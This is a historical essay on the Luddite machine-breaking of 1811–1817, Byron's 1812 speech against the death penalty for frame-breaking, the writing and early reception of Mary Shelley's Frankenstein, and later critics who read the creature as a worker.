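# Frankenstein, the Luddites and machine-breaking, from 1811 to the debate over AI and jobs

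## Machine-breaking and Byron's speech, 1811–1813

*Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* is a novel that the English writer Mary Shelley published in 1818. In it, a student named Victor Frankenstein makes a living being and abandons it in fright, and the unnamed creature turns on him. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1817 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The poet Lord Byron links the two subjects. He defended the Luddites in the House of Lords in 1812, and Shelley began the novel in his company in June 1816.

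Readers have since linked the novel to the machine-breakers in two ways that are easily confused. In the worker reading, the creature represents the working class, and Victor represents the employers or the state. In the machine reading, the creature represents a technology that escapes its maker or replaces people. This second reading appears in arguments about artificial intelligence and jobs. Both readings depend on an assumption about what the Luddites wanted. The events of 1811 and 1812 are hard to reconcile with the usual view that they hated machines in themselves.

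### Three trades, three machines

The name "Luddite" covers three separate disputes. According to a period account reprinted in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*, the hated machines were wide frames in Nottinghamshire, steam looms in Lancashire, and machinery for finishing woollen cloth in Yorkshire. Ned Ludd came from a Midlands story about a knitter's apprentice. In the story, his master told him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the machine, and Ned flattened its works with a hammer.

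That machine was a stocking frame, a hand-operated knitting machine that was already old by 1811. Most knitters in the villages around Nottingham rented their frames from merchants called hosiers, who paid them by the piece. The knitters owed the rent whether or not they had work. In *Engines of Mischief* (2006), the historian Adrian Randall traces the outbreak to falling piece rates in a shrinking market, to speculators who had bought up frames for the rental income and so increased the number of knitters, and to the wide frame. Knitters had long used the wide frame without dispute for pantaloons and other goods, but the quarrel began when hosiers used it for stockings. A proper stocking came off the frame already shaped, whereas the wide frame produced a flat cloth that was cut up and sewn together. These "cut-ups" were cheap and of poor quality, and they took so little skill that women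 and barely trained apprentices could make them for less pay.

In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* reported that the knitters broke frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and "deceptive to the eye". The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. The University of Nottingham also lists "truck", the practice of paying knitters in goods instead of money, among their grievances.

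Their methods suited these aims. Early in 1811, in the village of Arnold, knitters crept into workshops and took out the jack-wires, small parts that a frame could not run without, and left the rest alone. Knitters began smashing frames there on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham had won nothing. In November a band forced its way into a hosier's house at Bulwell under gunfire that killed one of the attackers. They broke every wide frame, spared the ordinary ones, and then wrecked the furniture in revenge. The knitters kept negotiating throughout, and when some hosiers agreed to better prices, the knitters published the names of the firms that had signed, so everyone knew whose property was now safe. By the end of November bands were also breaking frames that worked at reduced prices, and some that women worked.

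Nobody knows exactly how many frames the Luddites broke. *Luddite frame breaking*, by Knitting Together, counts 63 in Arnold in March 1811, two hundred more across Nottinghamshire in the next three weeks, and over eight hundred by 1812. Randall counts fifty in Arnold. Matthew Roberts (2017) considers the evidence too thin for a true total, so he counts incidents instead in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*. He finds 151 in the Midlands during the two main bursts, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812. All but 27 were in Nottinghamshire, and most were in villages.

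Roberts also thinks historians have oversimplified the Midlands Luddites. Just under a quarter of the incidents he counts were something other than frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. He sees these incidents as an old kind of rural protest by people who had lost common land, got little poor relief and could no longer get by. This fits poorly with the view of Luddites as trade negotiators, but both accounts may describe the same villages. A knitter could want the old price for a stocking and burn a farmer's haystack in the same winter.

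In Yorkshire, by contrast, machines did threaten to end the croppers' trade. *Writings of the Luddites* (Kevin Binfield, 2004) describes croppers as skilled men who trimmed the nap, or raised surface, of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill, an older machine banned since the reign of Edward VI, raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it. Parliament repealed the old protective laws in 1809. From February 1812, bands with blackened faces raided the small workshops near Huddersfield at night, but even here they chose their targets. At Honley they smashed a shearing frame that its owner had already taken apart because he feared them, but left all his hand shears undamaged.

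By April the small masters had given in or lost their frames, which left the big mills as targets. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds, with flagstones across the windows to fire from behind and soldiers inside every night. A large force of Luddites attacked it that month with sledgehammers and then axes, under heavy fire, and withdrew just as the defenders were fixing bayonets. They left behind two dying men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, neither of whom worked in wool. After the attack failed, some of the croppers turned on the owners. Shots fired at Cartwright missed, but later in April gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on the road home from Huddersfield market.

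In Lancashire and Cheshire, rioters attacked power looms, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit. The looms stood in factories, so the attackers came in crowds, often in daylight. The attacks often grew out of riots over food prices. At Middleton, the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill shot five rioters dead. The crowd returned the next day with miners carrying muskets and destroyed Burton's house. At Westhoughton, on 24 April, rioters burned down a mill with about 170 steam looms.

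By then the government had deployed about 7,000 troops around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, according to Randall. That total is slightly higher than the 12,000 later writers often repeat. There were also local militia, and one estimate puts the whole force at 35,000.

All three districts had been through the same bad years. The Orders in Council, Britain's trade blockade against Napoleon, had provoked the United States into closing its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. Binfield says that machines were not "even the major" threat to these workers, only the easiest one to attack. That seems right for the knitters but is harder to accept for the croppers, because the shearing frame would still have replaced them if trade had revived.

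### The Frame-Work Bill and Byron's speech

Parliament's *Protection of Stocking Frames*, an act of 1788, already punished frame-breaking with seven to fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony). On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make the penalty death.

Ryder's opponents in the Commons objected that nobody had yet been convicted under the 1788 act, because nobody would inform, so he could not know that the old penalty was too mild. The law reformer Samuel Romilly added that the bill, as drafted, could hang an idle apprentice who broke a tool after a quarrel with his master, but did nothing about the conspiracy that everyone feared. Ministers answered that terror would deter. Bathurst, who spoke for the bill, thought public peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". The House voted 94 to 17 for the second reading,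 as Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records, and passed the bill three days later. On that last day, according to Hansard, a minister recommended it "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would work.

Byron was twenty-four, had inherited his peerage and had never spoken in the Lords. He had spent Christmas at Newstead, his house in Nottinghamshire. In a letter of 4 February, *To Samuel Rogers*, he offered to move for a committee of inquiry and predicted "the most unhappy consequences" unless the government tried conciliation soon. He took advice from Lord Holland, a leading opposition peer. Holland attacked the bill at its first reading on 24 February because there had been no inquiry into its effects, as Luddite Bicentenary's *First reading of the Frame-breaking Bill in the House of Lords* (2012) shows from a newspaper report. The next day Byron wrote to Holland that he feared seeming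 too lenient and "half a frame-breaker myself", a line quoted in King's Collections' *Introduction to: Britannia*.

Byron spoke on 27 February. Hansard printed the speech, and R. C. Dallas printed it again in 1824 with only small differences in wording. *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*, on History of Information, reproduces the Dallas version.

Byron began by saying that during his short stay in the county "not twelve hours elapsed without some fresh act of violence". On the day he left, he heard that men had broken forty frames the evening before. He said the rioters had committed "every outrage short of actual bloodshed". The Luddites had shed no blood by then, though one of them had died at Bulwell. Troops, police and magistrates had all turned out and achieved nothing, he said, and had caught only men guilty of "the capital crime of Poverty".

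Byron argued that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven a large and once honest body of people to acts so dangerous to themselves. He partly blamed the new frames. With one kind in particular, "one man performed the work of many", and the others lost their jobs. He said the work was also bad, unsaleable at home, rushed out for export, and known in the trade as "Spider work". The men, he added sarcastically, had in their ignorance failed to rejoice at improvements "so beneficial to mankind", and had foolishly imagined that the welfare of the industrious poor mattered more than the enrichment of a few individuals.

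Byron then dropped the sarcasm and conceded a point that people who quote the speech tend to leave out. When the country's trade was better, he said, the larger machinery "might have been beneficial to the master without being detrimental to the servant". It now did harm because goods lay "rotting in warehouses, without a prospect of exportation". He traced the "real cause" to eighteen years of destructive war policy rather than to the frames, and said that policy had ruined everybody's comfort, not just the knitters'.

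In the middle of the speech, Byron described the burdens of repression. Soldiers had marched from Nottingham to Bulwell and on to Mansfield, always arriving after the frames had been broken, and old women jeered at them. The county now had to support "an idle military and a starving population". Byron reminded the Lords that the people they called a mob worked their fields, served in their houses and manned their navy, and said that "a mob too often speaks the sentiments of the people". Britain had recently sent generous relief to Portugal, and he said a tenth of that sum would have made the bayonet and the gibbet unnecessary at home.

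Finally, Byron attacked the bill itself. He argued that men who had faced bayonets out of hunger would not fear the gallows, and that witnesses who had refused to inform when the penalty was transportation were hardly likely to do so when it was death. To enforce such a law, the government would have to hang people in every field or put the county under martial law. He asked for an inquiry first, and complained that the Lords would deliberate for years over any measure of relief but pass "a death-bill" offhand. He ended by imagining a starving father on trial under the new act, and said that to convict him the court would still need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury, and a Jefferies for a Judge", a reference to the judge notorious for mass hangings in 1685.

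Byron objected to hanging and to the government's refusal to ask why the riots had happened, but he did not defend machine-breaking. He said the men's excesses were "to be deplored and condemned", acknowledged that the masters also had grievances, and said that knitters who connived at the breaking of frames in their keeping should share the punishment if an inquiry proved it.

### Was Byron right about the machines?

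The Lord Chancellor, Eldon, gave Byron his first answer the same evening, telling the House that the riots sprang from "a mistaken notion", since all these improvements in machinery worked to the men's own advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale opposed the bill but agreed with Eldon on this, arguing that "in a very short time" after any such improvement, the trade needed more labour than before. Two centuries later, the Adam Smith Institute's *Lord Byron defended the Luddites* makes much the same case. It argues that Byron was right to see the distress but "wrong and short-sighted" because he missed the new jobs, cheaper goods and higher living standards that machines would bring.

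This argument only partly answers Byron's speech. He had granted that machinery could help masters without hurting workers, but denied that it could do so in February 1812. Lauderdale's mechanism depends on demand. If a machine makes stockings cheaper and people buy many more of them, employers may well hire more workers, but with European and American ports shut there was no market for the extra stockings. In April 1812 a meeting of Yorkshire merchants and manufacturers heard that over £1,000,000 worth of cloth lay unsold in their warehouses, which closely matches Byron's description. Lauderdale himself blamed much of the distress on government policy and wanted an inquiry into the Orders in Council. The Institute's point about the long run may be entirely correct, but it would not have helped a knitter without bread that winter, and Byron made no prediction about the long run for it to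 refute.

Byron's account of the frames was weak. He described a new machine that replaced men by doing more work, but that was at most part of the knitters' complaint. The wide frame was an old machine, and they objected to what hosiers made on it and what hosiers paid. The Duke of Newcastle, the county's Lord Lieutenant, made the same mistake when he reported "a new machine" to the Home Office. Byron's aside about shoddy work came closer to the real complaint, and it also raises a problem for Eldon. If customers mistook cut-ups for proper stockings, some of the saving came from deceiving them, which people don't usually consider an improvement in the arts.

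The croppers would have been a harder case for both sides, because their machine did save labour and threatened to abolish their craft in good times as well as bad. Byron did not mention the croppers; the attacks in Yorkshire had begun only five days before he spoke.

Four days after the speech, Byron made his case again in verse with *An Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, published anonymously in the *Morning Chronicle*. The poem takes up Eldon's "mistake" and ironically proposes to end it by hanging the weavers in clusters round each factory. Two consecutive lines read "Men are more easily made than machinery" and "Stockings fetch better prices than lives". The poem ends with the hope that the first frames to break will be those of the fools "Who, when asked for a remedy, sent down a rope." Eight days after the poem appeared, *Childe Harold's Pilgrimage* made Byron famous, and according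 to *Byron's Romantic Celebrity*, most critics skip the "Ode" to get to it. He returned to the subject in 1816 with a "Song for the Luddites".

### The death penalty, 1812 to 1817

The speech changed nothing in the Lords. Lord Grenville, a former prime minister, pointed out that a person could hang under the bill for merely intending to damage a piece of lace. Lord Liverpool, who was in charge of the bill, replied that the clauses describing the offence came straight from the earlier law. The peers voted 32 to 17 against adjourning the debate, then gave the bill its second reading.

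*The Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March 1812 as 52 Geo. III c. 16. Anyone who destroyed a stocking or lace frame, or broke into a building intending to destroy one, would "suffer Death". A knitter who had someone else's frame in the house and found it broken had to tell the owner within twenty-four hours and a magistrate within forty-eight. The act was to lapse on 1 March 1814. It covered only hosiery and lace, so it did not apply to the shearing frames of Yorkshire or the power looms of Lancashire.

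Byron's forecast about witnesses had good support. George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham and an opponent of the Luddites, had told Ryder that his own informers warned they would stop talking once their evidence could get a man hanged. Randall judges that the new act proved as useless for prosecution as the one before it. That same month, the Nottinghamshire assizes convicted five men under the old act, which ministers had called a failure, and the judges sentenced them to transportation for seven or fourteen years. It is less clear whether the new act deterred frame-breaking. Randall thinks the threat of the gallows, together with more troops, did change the mood in the Midlands. But Roberts says frame-breaking there died out in February, before the act existed, and one member of the Commons had complained during the debates that Nottingham was already quiet.

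In January 1813 a special court at York tried the men accused of Luddite crimes in Yorkshire, and the authorities hanged seventeen of them, fourteen on a single day. They included George Mellor, one of Horsfall's killers, and men convicted of the attack on Rawfolds. Matthew Smith's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* presents the hangings as Byron's vision of gibbets come true. The image fits, but the law Byron opposed was not used against these men, because they had broken no stocking frames. It may never have been used to hang anyone. Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812* reports that judges seem to have preferred older statutes, though that is weak evidence that no one was hanged under the Act.

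On 20 December 1813, before the death penalty for frame-breaking was due to expire, Parliament's second *Frame Breaking Act* replaced it with transportation for life, or for at least seven years. Breaking a stocking frame was not in itself a capital offence for the next three and a half years, so the University of Nottingham must be wrong to say that James Towle was executed under the 1812 act for a raid on a Loughborough lace factory in 1816. On 11 July 1817, after the last Luddite attacks, Parliament's *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames* restored the death penalty until August 1820.

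## Writing Frankenstein during the last Luddite attacks, 1816–1818

Mary Shelley began Frankenstein in June 1816, the month of the last big Luddite raid, and finished correcting the draft on the day the last of the raiders hanged. When Parliament restored the death penalty for frame-breaking in July 1817, the novel was finished but had no publisher. It is hard to say how much the unrest meant to her, because she left few remarks about it, and the critic who relies most on one of them gives it the wrong date.

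### The novel and the unrest, side by side

Mary was eighteen when she reached Geneva in May 1816. She came with the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, whom she would marry that December, their baby son, and her stepsister Claire Clairmont, who was pregnant with Byron's child. Byron took a villa a few minutes' walk away and proposed that everyone write a ghost story. The Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology*, compiled from letters and diaries, cannot establish which day he proposed it, but on 17 June Byron's doctor, John Polidori, noted that everyone except himself had begun.

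In 1831 Mary recalled that Byron and Percy had talked that summer about "the nature of the principle of life" and whether electricity might revive a corpse. Polidori noted a conversation with Percy on "whether man was to be thought merely an instrument". Neither passage mentions the Luddites. Byron may well have told the party about his 1812 speech, but this can't be checked because Mary's journal for those weeks is lost.

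*Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks* (Robinson, 1996) divides Mary Shelley's writing of the book into three stages. She wrote a short first version, now lost, in the summer of 1816. She then worked on the full draft, in two notebooks, until 17 April 1817, and made the fair copy for publishers between 18 April and 13 May.

| Date | The novel | The unrest |
|---|---|---|
| June 1816 | Mary begins her story at Geneva, by about 17 June | On the night of 28 June, raiders smash more than fifty lace machines at Loughborough |
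| November 1816 | On the 20th, at Bath, she reaches the end of what became the first volume | On the 20th, James Towle hangs at Leicester for his part in the raid |
| March 1817 | She moves to Marlow on the 18th and writes "every day" | Parliament suspends habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without trial |
| April 1817 | On the 17th she finishes correcting the draft | On the 17th, six more of the raiders hang at Leicester |
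| June 1817 | On the 18th she records that the manuscript has come back | On the night of the 9th, armed men set out from Pentrich in Derbyshire |
| November 1817 | On the 24th her father, William Godwin, finishes reading the proofs | On the 7th, three of the Pentrich men hang at Derby |
| January 1818 | Lackington publishes the novel on the 1st | |

The Loughborough raiders attacked the factory of John Heathcoat, who had patented a machine for making lace net. They held his workers at gunpoint and shot a guard, who survived. A jury convicted Towle of the shooting, and the other six were later convicted on accomplices' evidence and hanged. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

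Unlike the Luddite attacks, the Pentrich rising aimed to bring in a new government. Two or three hundred labourers, stockingers and ironworkers marched towards Nottingham with pikes and a few guns, intending to join a national revolution. A government spy known as Oliver had encouraged them to expect one, but it did not exist. Although their leader, Jeremiah Brandreth, was an out-of-work knitter, the marchers broke no frames.

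Two of the dates match to the day. On 20 November, the day Towle was hanged in Leicester, Mary finished the volume that ends with the execution of Justine, a servant hanged for a murder that the creature committed. She can't have had Towle's death in mind when she wrote the chapter, because the news had not yet reached Bath. She could have read about his trial that August, though, or about other hangings at almost any time in those years. Pentrich came too late to affect the draft. By then the manuscript had been with the publisher John Murray for some weeks, and the only changes left to make were in proof.

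Mary also had griefs closer to home. Her half-sister Fanny killed herself in October 1816, and in December Percy's first wife, Harriet, was found drowned. In March 1817 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, refused Percy custody of his two children by Harriet. Eldon had told Byron in 1812 that the rioters misunderstood machinery. Mary did not need the attacks in Nottingham to give her the idea of a maker who deserts what he has made. In the spring of 1816, before she began the book, Claire had used much the same image about a love affair, writing to Byron that "the Creator ought not to destroy his Creature".

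### The story

Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, assembles a body from dead parts and brings it to life. He finds it hideous and runs out of the room. The creature wanders off with no name and no language, and eventually hides in a hovel against the wall of a cottage. At night the creature gathers firewood for the poor family inside, the De Laceys, who never learn who does it.

The creature teaches himself to speak by listening to the family, and then teaches himself to read. Through the wall he hears the son, Felix, reading aloud from Volney's *Ruins of Empires*, a radical history of how societies rise and fall. In *Ned Ludd & Queen Mab*, a pamphlet on the Luddites and the loss of common land, Linebaugh describes this as the scene where a product of science learns about the social effects of economic change. The novel comes closest to the subject of labour here, when the creature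 hears of "immense wealth and squalid poverty" and concludes that a man with neither money nor family must spend his strength "for the profit of the chosen few".

When the creature finally shows himself, the blind father receives him kindly, but Felix beats him and the family flees. The creature burns down the empty cottage. He then saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him. Soon afterwards he kills Victor's young brother William, and the court hangs Justine for the murder.

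The creature confronts Victor on a glacier and tells him that he was born good, but "misery made me a fiend". He promises that if Victor makes him a mate, the two of them will live far from people. Victor agrees and starts work, but he imagines the pair breeding "a race of devils" that could endanger the human species, and he tears the second body apart. In revenge the creature kills Victor's closest friend, Clerval, and later Victor's bride on their wedding night. Victor chases him into the Arctic and dies there. The creature, full of remorse, leaves across the ice, promising to burn himself to death.

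The story lacks several things that later readers have looked for. It has no factory and no wages, Victor never sets the creature to work, and nobody loses a job to him. The creature is made of flesh, not machinery, and he weeps at the death of the hero in a novel by Goethe. In her 1831 account of the dream behind the book, Mary wrote that the body stirred "on the working of some powerful engine", but that engine only starts him, and the novel barely describes the equipment. Interpreting him as a worker or a machine may still produce a good reading, but the first requires treating his neglect as a symbol of something outside the plot, and the second requires treating his body that way.

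### What the Shelleys and Byron wrote about the unrest

Percy had followed the Luddites from the start. In December 1811, when he was nineteen, he wrote from Keswick to his friend Elizabeth Hitchener that workers were starving and that troops had gone to Nottingham. He added a curse on the soldiers if they killed any of the town's hungry people. Early in 1813, after the mass hangings at York, Harriet Shelley asked the publisher Thomas Hookham whether the public would support a subscription for the dead men's children and, if so, to put down her name and Percy's. In the letter she expressed pity for the families but gave no opinion about shearing frames.

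*Queen Mab*, the long political poem that Percy printed in 1813, comes nearer to machinery. In it he wrote that obedience makes "of the human frame, a mechanized automaton". In a note, which Linebaugh quotes, Percy remarked that a factory master counts on getting human labour as confidently as he counts on his machines. Mary knew the poem well, since Percy had given her a copy in 1814. But Percy's complaint was that power turns people into machines, while the croppers complained that a machine would leave them without work.

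Percy still did not support frame-breaking. McKusick (2007), in *Steven E. Jones. Against Technology*, a review of Jones's history of the Luddite idea, says that he sympathised with the workers but "did not condone their violent tactics". His 1817 publications support this. In March, signing himself "the Hermit of Marlow", he proposed a national poll on whether the people wanted a reformed Parliament. In November he used the same signature for *An Address to the People on the Death of the Princess Charlotte*. The princess had died in childbirth the day before the Derby executions. Percy contrasted the public grief for her with the silence over Brandreth and the two men who died with him. He blamed the government and its spies, and his fury was directed at them rather than at machinery.

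On 24 December 1816 Byron wrote from Venice to the poet Thomas Moore, who was living in Derbyshire, to ask how "the breakers of frames" were getting on. He enclosed the verses now known as "Song for the Luddites", in which the weavers swap the shuttle for the sword and shout "down with all kings but King Ludd". In the song he cheers the violence he had deplored in the House of Lords. He may not have meant it very seriously, since he told Moore that he had written it mainly to shock a neighbour of Moore's. The song can't have influenced Frankenstein much, because Byron and the Shelleys had parted in August and Moore did not publish it until 1830.

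### Mary Shelley and the Cobbett letter

Mary herself certainly favoured reform. In March 1817 she wrote to Leigh Hunt, editor of the radical weekly *The Examiner*, that the boldness of his latest issue had given her "extreme pleasure".

She also saw textile workers up close. In a note to Percy's poems that she published in 1839, she remembered the women of Marlow as lacemakers who lost their health at sedentary work "for which they were very ill paid". She and Percy visited the poor there and gave what help they could. The women made lace by hand, and Heathcoat's machines, which the Loughborough raiders smashed, imitated the net that hand lacemakers produced. A writer who feared machines might have mentioned this, but Mary blamed the poverty there on the end of the war, a bad harvest and the Poor Laws. Her explanation is much like Byron's in 1812, except that he also put some of the blame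 on the new frames.

Mary Shelley's sharpest political remark from these years was about William Cobbett, the journalist whose cheap *Political Register* reached more working people than any other paper. She wrote to Percy from Marlow on 30 September 1817 that Cobbett seemed to be drawing up a list of people to punish. She thought a revolution would not be bloodless if he had any power in it, because "he encourages in the multitude the worst possible human passion revenge".

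The year 1816, which Edith Gardner gives for this letter in *Revolutionary Readings*, must be wrong. Gardner takes the creature to represent the Luddites, and her date would make the letter valuable evidence, because Mary would have been worrying about popular revenge just as she began to draft a novel about it. Mary did stay with a friend at Marlow in September 1816, but by the 25th she was back in Bath with Percy and had no reason to write to him. The couple took their house in Marlow in March 1817. In late September of that year she was there with a new baby while he was in London on business, and she wrote to him every few days. Gardner cites page 49 of the published letters. According to the Shelley-Godwin Archive, page 47 of the same volume has a letter of 28 September 1817 and page 51 has one of 5 October 1817. Cobbett also did not bring out his cheap edition until November 1816.

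So Mary wrote the letter on 30 September 1817, more than four months after she had finished the fair copy. It can't be a source for the creature's revenge. If there was any influence, the year she had spent imagining what an injured outcast might do more likely shaped how she read Cobbett.

Mary Shelley changed the novel in proof in October. No proof sheets survive, but differences between the draft and the printed text suggest what she altered. On 20 October she visited the monument to John Hampden, who died fighting Charles I, and she then seems to have added a visit to his tomb to Victor's travels in England. Victor calls Hampden "illustrious" and a "patriot". She was willing to have her narrator honour an armed rebel three weeks after shuddering at Cobbett, so she apparently objected to vengeance more than to resistance.

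Percy held the same view. In *A Philosophical View of Reform*, which he wrote about two years later and never published, he attacked "vulgar agitators" for teaching the poor to want "Retribution", a word Mary had called an "abominable Christian name" for revenge. He went on to write that "Men having been injured, desire to injure in return," which could also summarize the plot of *Frankenstein*.

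Mary's letter about Cobbett also has less to do with the Luddites than Gardner's use of it implies. In it, she expressed fear of a political purge. Cobbett had published an open letter to the Luddites in November 1816, in which he argued against breaking frames by telling them that machinery was not the cause of their misery.

It is unclear whether Mary ever mentioned the Luddites by name. Gardner states that Mary's journals and letters refer to them, but her example is the Cobbett letter, and the lines she quotes from it are about Cobbett. The Archive's chronology draws on the journal almost day by day for the months of drafting and includes no such reference. This is only weak evidence that Mary never mentioned them, because the compiler was looking for references to the novel and part of the journal is lost. Still, an argument based on Mary's interest in the Luddites needs a passage that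 shows it.

### What the first readers took the moral to be

Lackington published the book anonymously, in three volumes, with a dedication to Godwin. Percy had negotiated with publishers, telling them the author was a friend, and he also wrote the preface. In it he wrote that the book aimed to show "the amiableness of domestic affection, and the excellence of universal virtue", and warned readers not to draw any philosophical doctrine from it.

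Percy Shelley was franker in a review he wrote at about this time, which was published only after his death. He argued that the creature's crimes follow inevitably from how people treat him, not from inborn evil. He considered the book's direct moral to be "Treat a person ill and he will become wicked". Percy was hardly a neutral reviewer, but he had corrected the manuscript and discussed the story with Mary since August 1816, so he is a good witness to what she meant. His moral fits the reading of the creature as a worker well, but it applies equally to a child, a convict or a foreigner, and he did not single out workers.

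Walter Scott saw the same cause and effect in his review for *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine*, writing that the creature turns savage on "finding all his approaches to society repelled with injurious violence". John Wilson Croker, reviewing the novel in the Tory *Quarterly Review*, denied that it taught any lesson, but complained that its author wrote in the spirit of Godwin's school. Godwin had argued in the 1790s that bad institutions make people vicious, so Croker had recognised the moral Percy drew from the novel, though he did not call it a moral.

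The reviewer for *La Belle Assemblée*, a women's magazine, hoped that the author meant to teach that "the presumptive works of man must be frightful, vile, and horrible". This places the fault in making the creature, whereas Percy placed it in how people treated him afterwards. The reviewer was thinking of impiety rather than industry, but reading the novel as being about machines requires much the same premise.

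None of these reviewers mentioned machine-breakers. They wrote within a year of the last Leicester hangings, for readers who had followed the Luddites in the newspapers since 1811, and could have made the comparison if it had occurred to them.

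## How the novel was applied to workers and factories, 1824–1994

In March 1824 George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, argued in the House of Commons against freeing the slaves of the British West Indies all at once, and compared a freed slave to the monster in *Frankenstein*. In 1835 the chemist Andrew Ure praised an automatic spinning machine as the work of "our modern Prometheus", which echoes Mary Shelley's subtitle, because he expected the machine to end strikes and keep labourers under control. Literary critics of the 1970s and 1980s read the monster as a labourer and took his side, and in 1994 Edith Gardner argued in detail that he was a Luddite.

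### A freed slave and an Iron Man

Canning was presenting the government's plan for Trinidad, under which overseers could no longer whip women or use the whip to drive men at work, owners could not split up families when they sold them, and slaves could buy their freedom. Thomas Fowell Buxton, an abolitionist MP, wanted to free the children of the existing slaves outright. According to Hansard, Canning answered that a slave had a man's strength but "the intellect only of a child", and that freeing him suddenly would repeat the mistake in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance", whose hero cannot give his creature "a perception of right and wrong" and "recoils from the monster which he has made". Canning said he wanted neither permanent slavery nor immediate abolition, but that if he had to choose he might "prefer things remaining as they are".

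Canning had the plot wrong. The creature in the novel knows right from wrong, and reading Plutarch fills him with "ardour for virtue". He turns violent because people drive him away. Canning may have been thinking of Richard Brinsley Peake's 1823 stage version, in which the creature is mute and so cannot explain himself. Either way, Canning reversed the moral that Percy Shelley had drawn. He saw the danger in treating the creature too generously, and he left the slave owners, who had done the mistreating, out of the comparison.

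Ure's machine was the self-acting mule. A skilled man controlled an ordinary mule as it drew out and twisted cotton into yarn. He earned good wages and often went on strike for higher pay. The engineer Richard Roberts took out his first patent for an automatic version in 1825. Endersby (2022), in *Robots in Science Fiction*, calls it the first robot in British factories. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Ure used the workers' name for it, the "Iron Man", and wrote that it had "strangled the Hydra of misrule" while still in its cradle. He concluded that with science on the side of capital, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

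Ure could have used the phrase "modern Prometheus" without having the novel in mind, since Kant had called Benjamin Franklin much the same thing in the 1750s. But Ure had tried something close to Victor's experiment himself. In Glasgow in November 1818, he ran current from a large battery through the body of a hanged murderer. In his account, which EconoSpeak's *SCIOD 7* (2014) quotes, the face showed "rage, horror, despair, anguish, and ghastly smiles", and one spectator fainted. Ure thought a different procedure might have revived the man. The experiment came too late to influence the first edition of *Frankenstein*, but Russell Smith allows in *Frankenstein in the automatic factory* (2019) that it may have influenced Mary's 1831 revisions, if she heard about it.

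Ure also imagined the whole factory as a "vast automaton" with mechanical and intellectual organs. Karl Marx used the image against him, describing "a mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories". Ure and Marx disagreed about who should benefit from the machine, but both thought employers could use it as a weapon. In this respect the mule differed from the wide frame, which knitters had worked for years before they began to break it.

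E. C. Tufnell, a government factory commissioner whom Ure admired and sometimes copied word for word, predicted that the mule would give "a death blow to the Spinners' Union". Smith, drawing on the work of labour historians, reports that adult men kept most of the mule-spinning jobs, partly because employers thought it took a man's authority to beat and frighten the children who assisted at the machines. But the men's wages fell considerably, and they became less militant. The machine did much of what Ure wanted without replacing most of the spinners, so most of the damage would not have shown up in a count of lost jobs.

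For the rest of the century, writers and cartoonists mostly followed Canning in using the creature to represent people. In *Mary Barton* (1848), a novel about Manchester, Elizabeth Gaskell compared uneducated workers to a monster without a soul, but asked on behalf of her own class, "Why have we made them what they are". Mellor (1988), in *A Feminist Critique of Science*, credits Gaskell with being the first to identify the monster with the British working class. A cartoonist had come close to this in 1833, after the Reform Act, by drawing the power of the masses as a devilish creature overwhelming the privileged people who had let it loose.

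### The creature as a worker, 1979–1988

Political writers were calling rebels monsters well before *Frankenstein*. Sterrenburg (1979), in *Mary Shelley's Monster*, traces the image through the British reaction against the French Revolution. Edmund Burke, the best-known opponent of the revolution, called military democracy "a species of political monster" that always devours the people who produced it. In George Walker's novel *The Vagabond* (1798), a follower of Godwin lectures a crowd on utopia until it riots, then cries out that "this many-headed monster will devour us". The French priest Augustin Barruel blamed the revolution on the Illuminati, a secret society at Ingolstadt, which he said had engendered a "monster called Jacobin". Percy read parts of Barruel aloud to Mary in 1814, and Victor makes his creature in Ingolstadt.

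Radicals had their own version. Mary Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, granted in 1794 that some of the Paris rioters were monsters but blamed the despotism that had bred them. The creature makes the same argument about himself, and Sterrenburg calls him "a very philosophical rebel". Gardner and others have used Sterrenburg's essay to support the worker reading, although its main argument goes against that reading. He thinks Mary Shelley moved an image of the revolutionary crowd into a family and a single mind, removing "virtually all reference to collective movements".

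Moretti (1982), in *The Dialectic of Fear*, compared the creature to a whole class, the proletariat, which lives by selling its labour. Neither has a name or an individuality, and people speak of "the Frankenstein monster" as they might of "a Ford worker". Both are also "collective" and artificial. Victor builds his creature from many bodies, which Moretti takes to be those of the poor, whom the end of feudalism had driven into crime and early death. In this reading, Victor is the capitalist who, in Marx's phrase, produces his own grave-diggers.

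This accounts well for Victor's decision to assemble a man from pieces when he might have revived a whole corpse, although some of the pieces came from a slaughterhouse. *The Monster Speaks* (Baldick, 1987) relates the patchwork body to a broader complaint. In the 1790s Friedrich Schiller had written that the division of labour was reducing people to fragments, and society to a clumsy mechanism pieced together from them. If the creature comes out of that tradition, he resembles a whole society, including its employers.

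Paul O'Flinn was the first critic to discuss the Luddites at any length, in his 1983 article "Production and Reproduction". As Gardner quotes him, he argued that a class the bourgeoisie creates and then rejects will eventually turn on the bourgeoisie "in fury and vengeance", as the creature turns on Victor. He also found the same cycle of "murders and reprisals" in the novel and in the Luddite years. That phrase fits the novel better, because the Luddites killed very few people, while mill guards and hangmen killed dozens of Luddites. The novelist Thomas Pynchon also discussed the Luddites a year later, but in an essay about technology.

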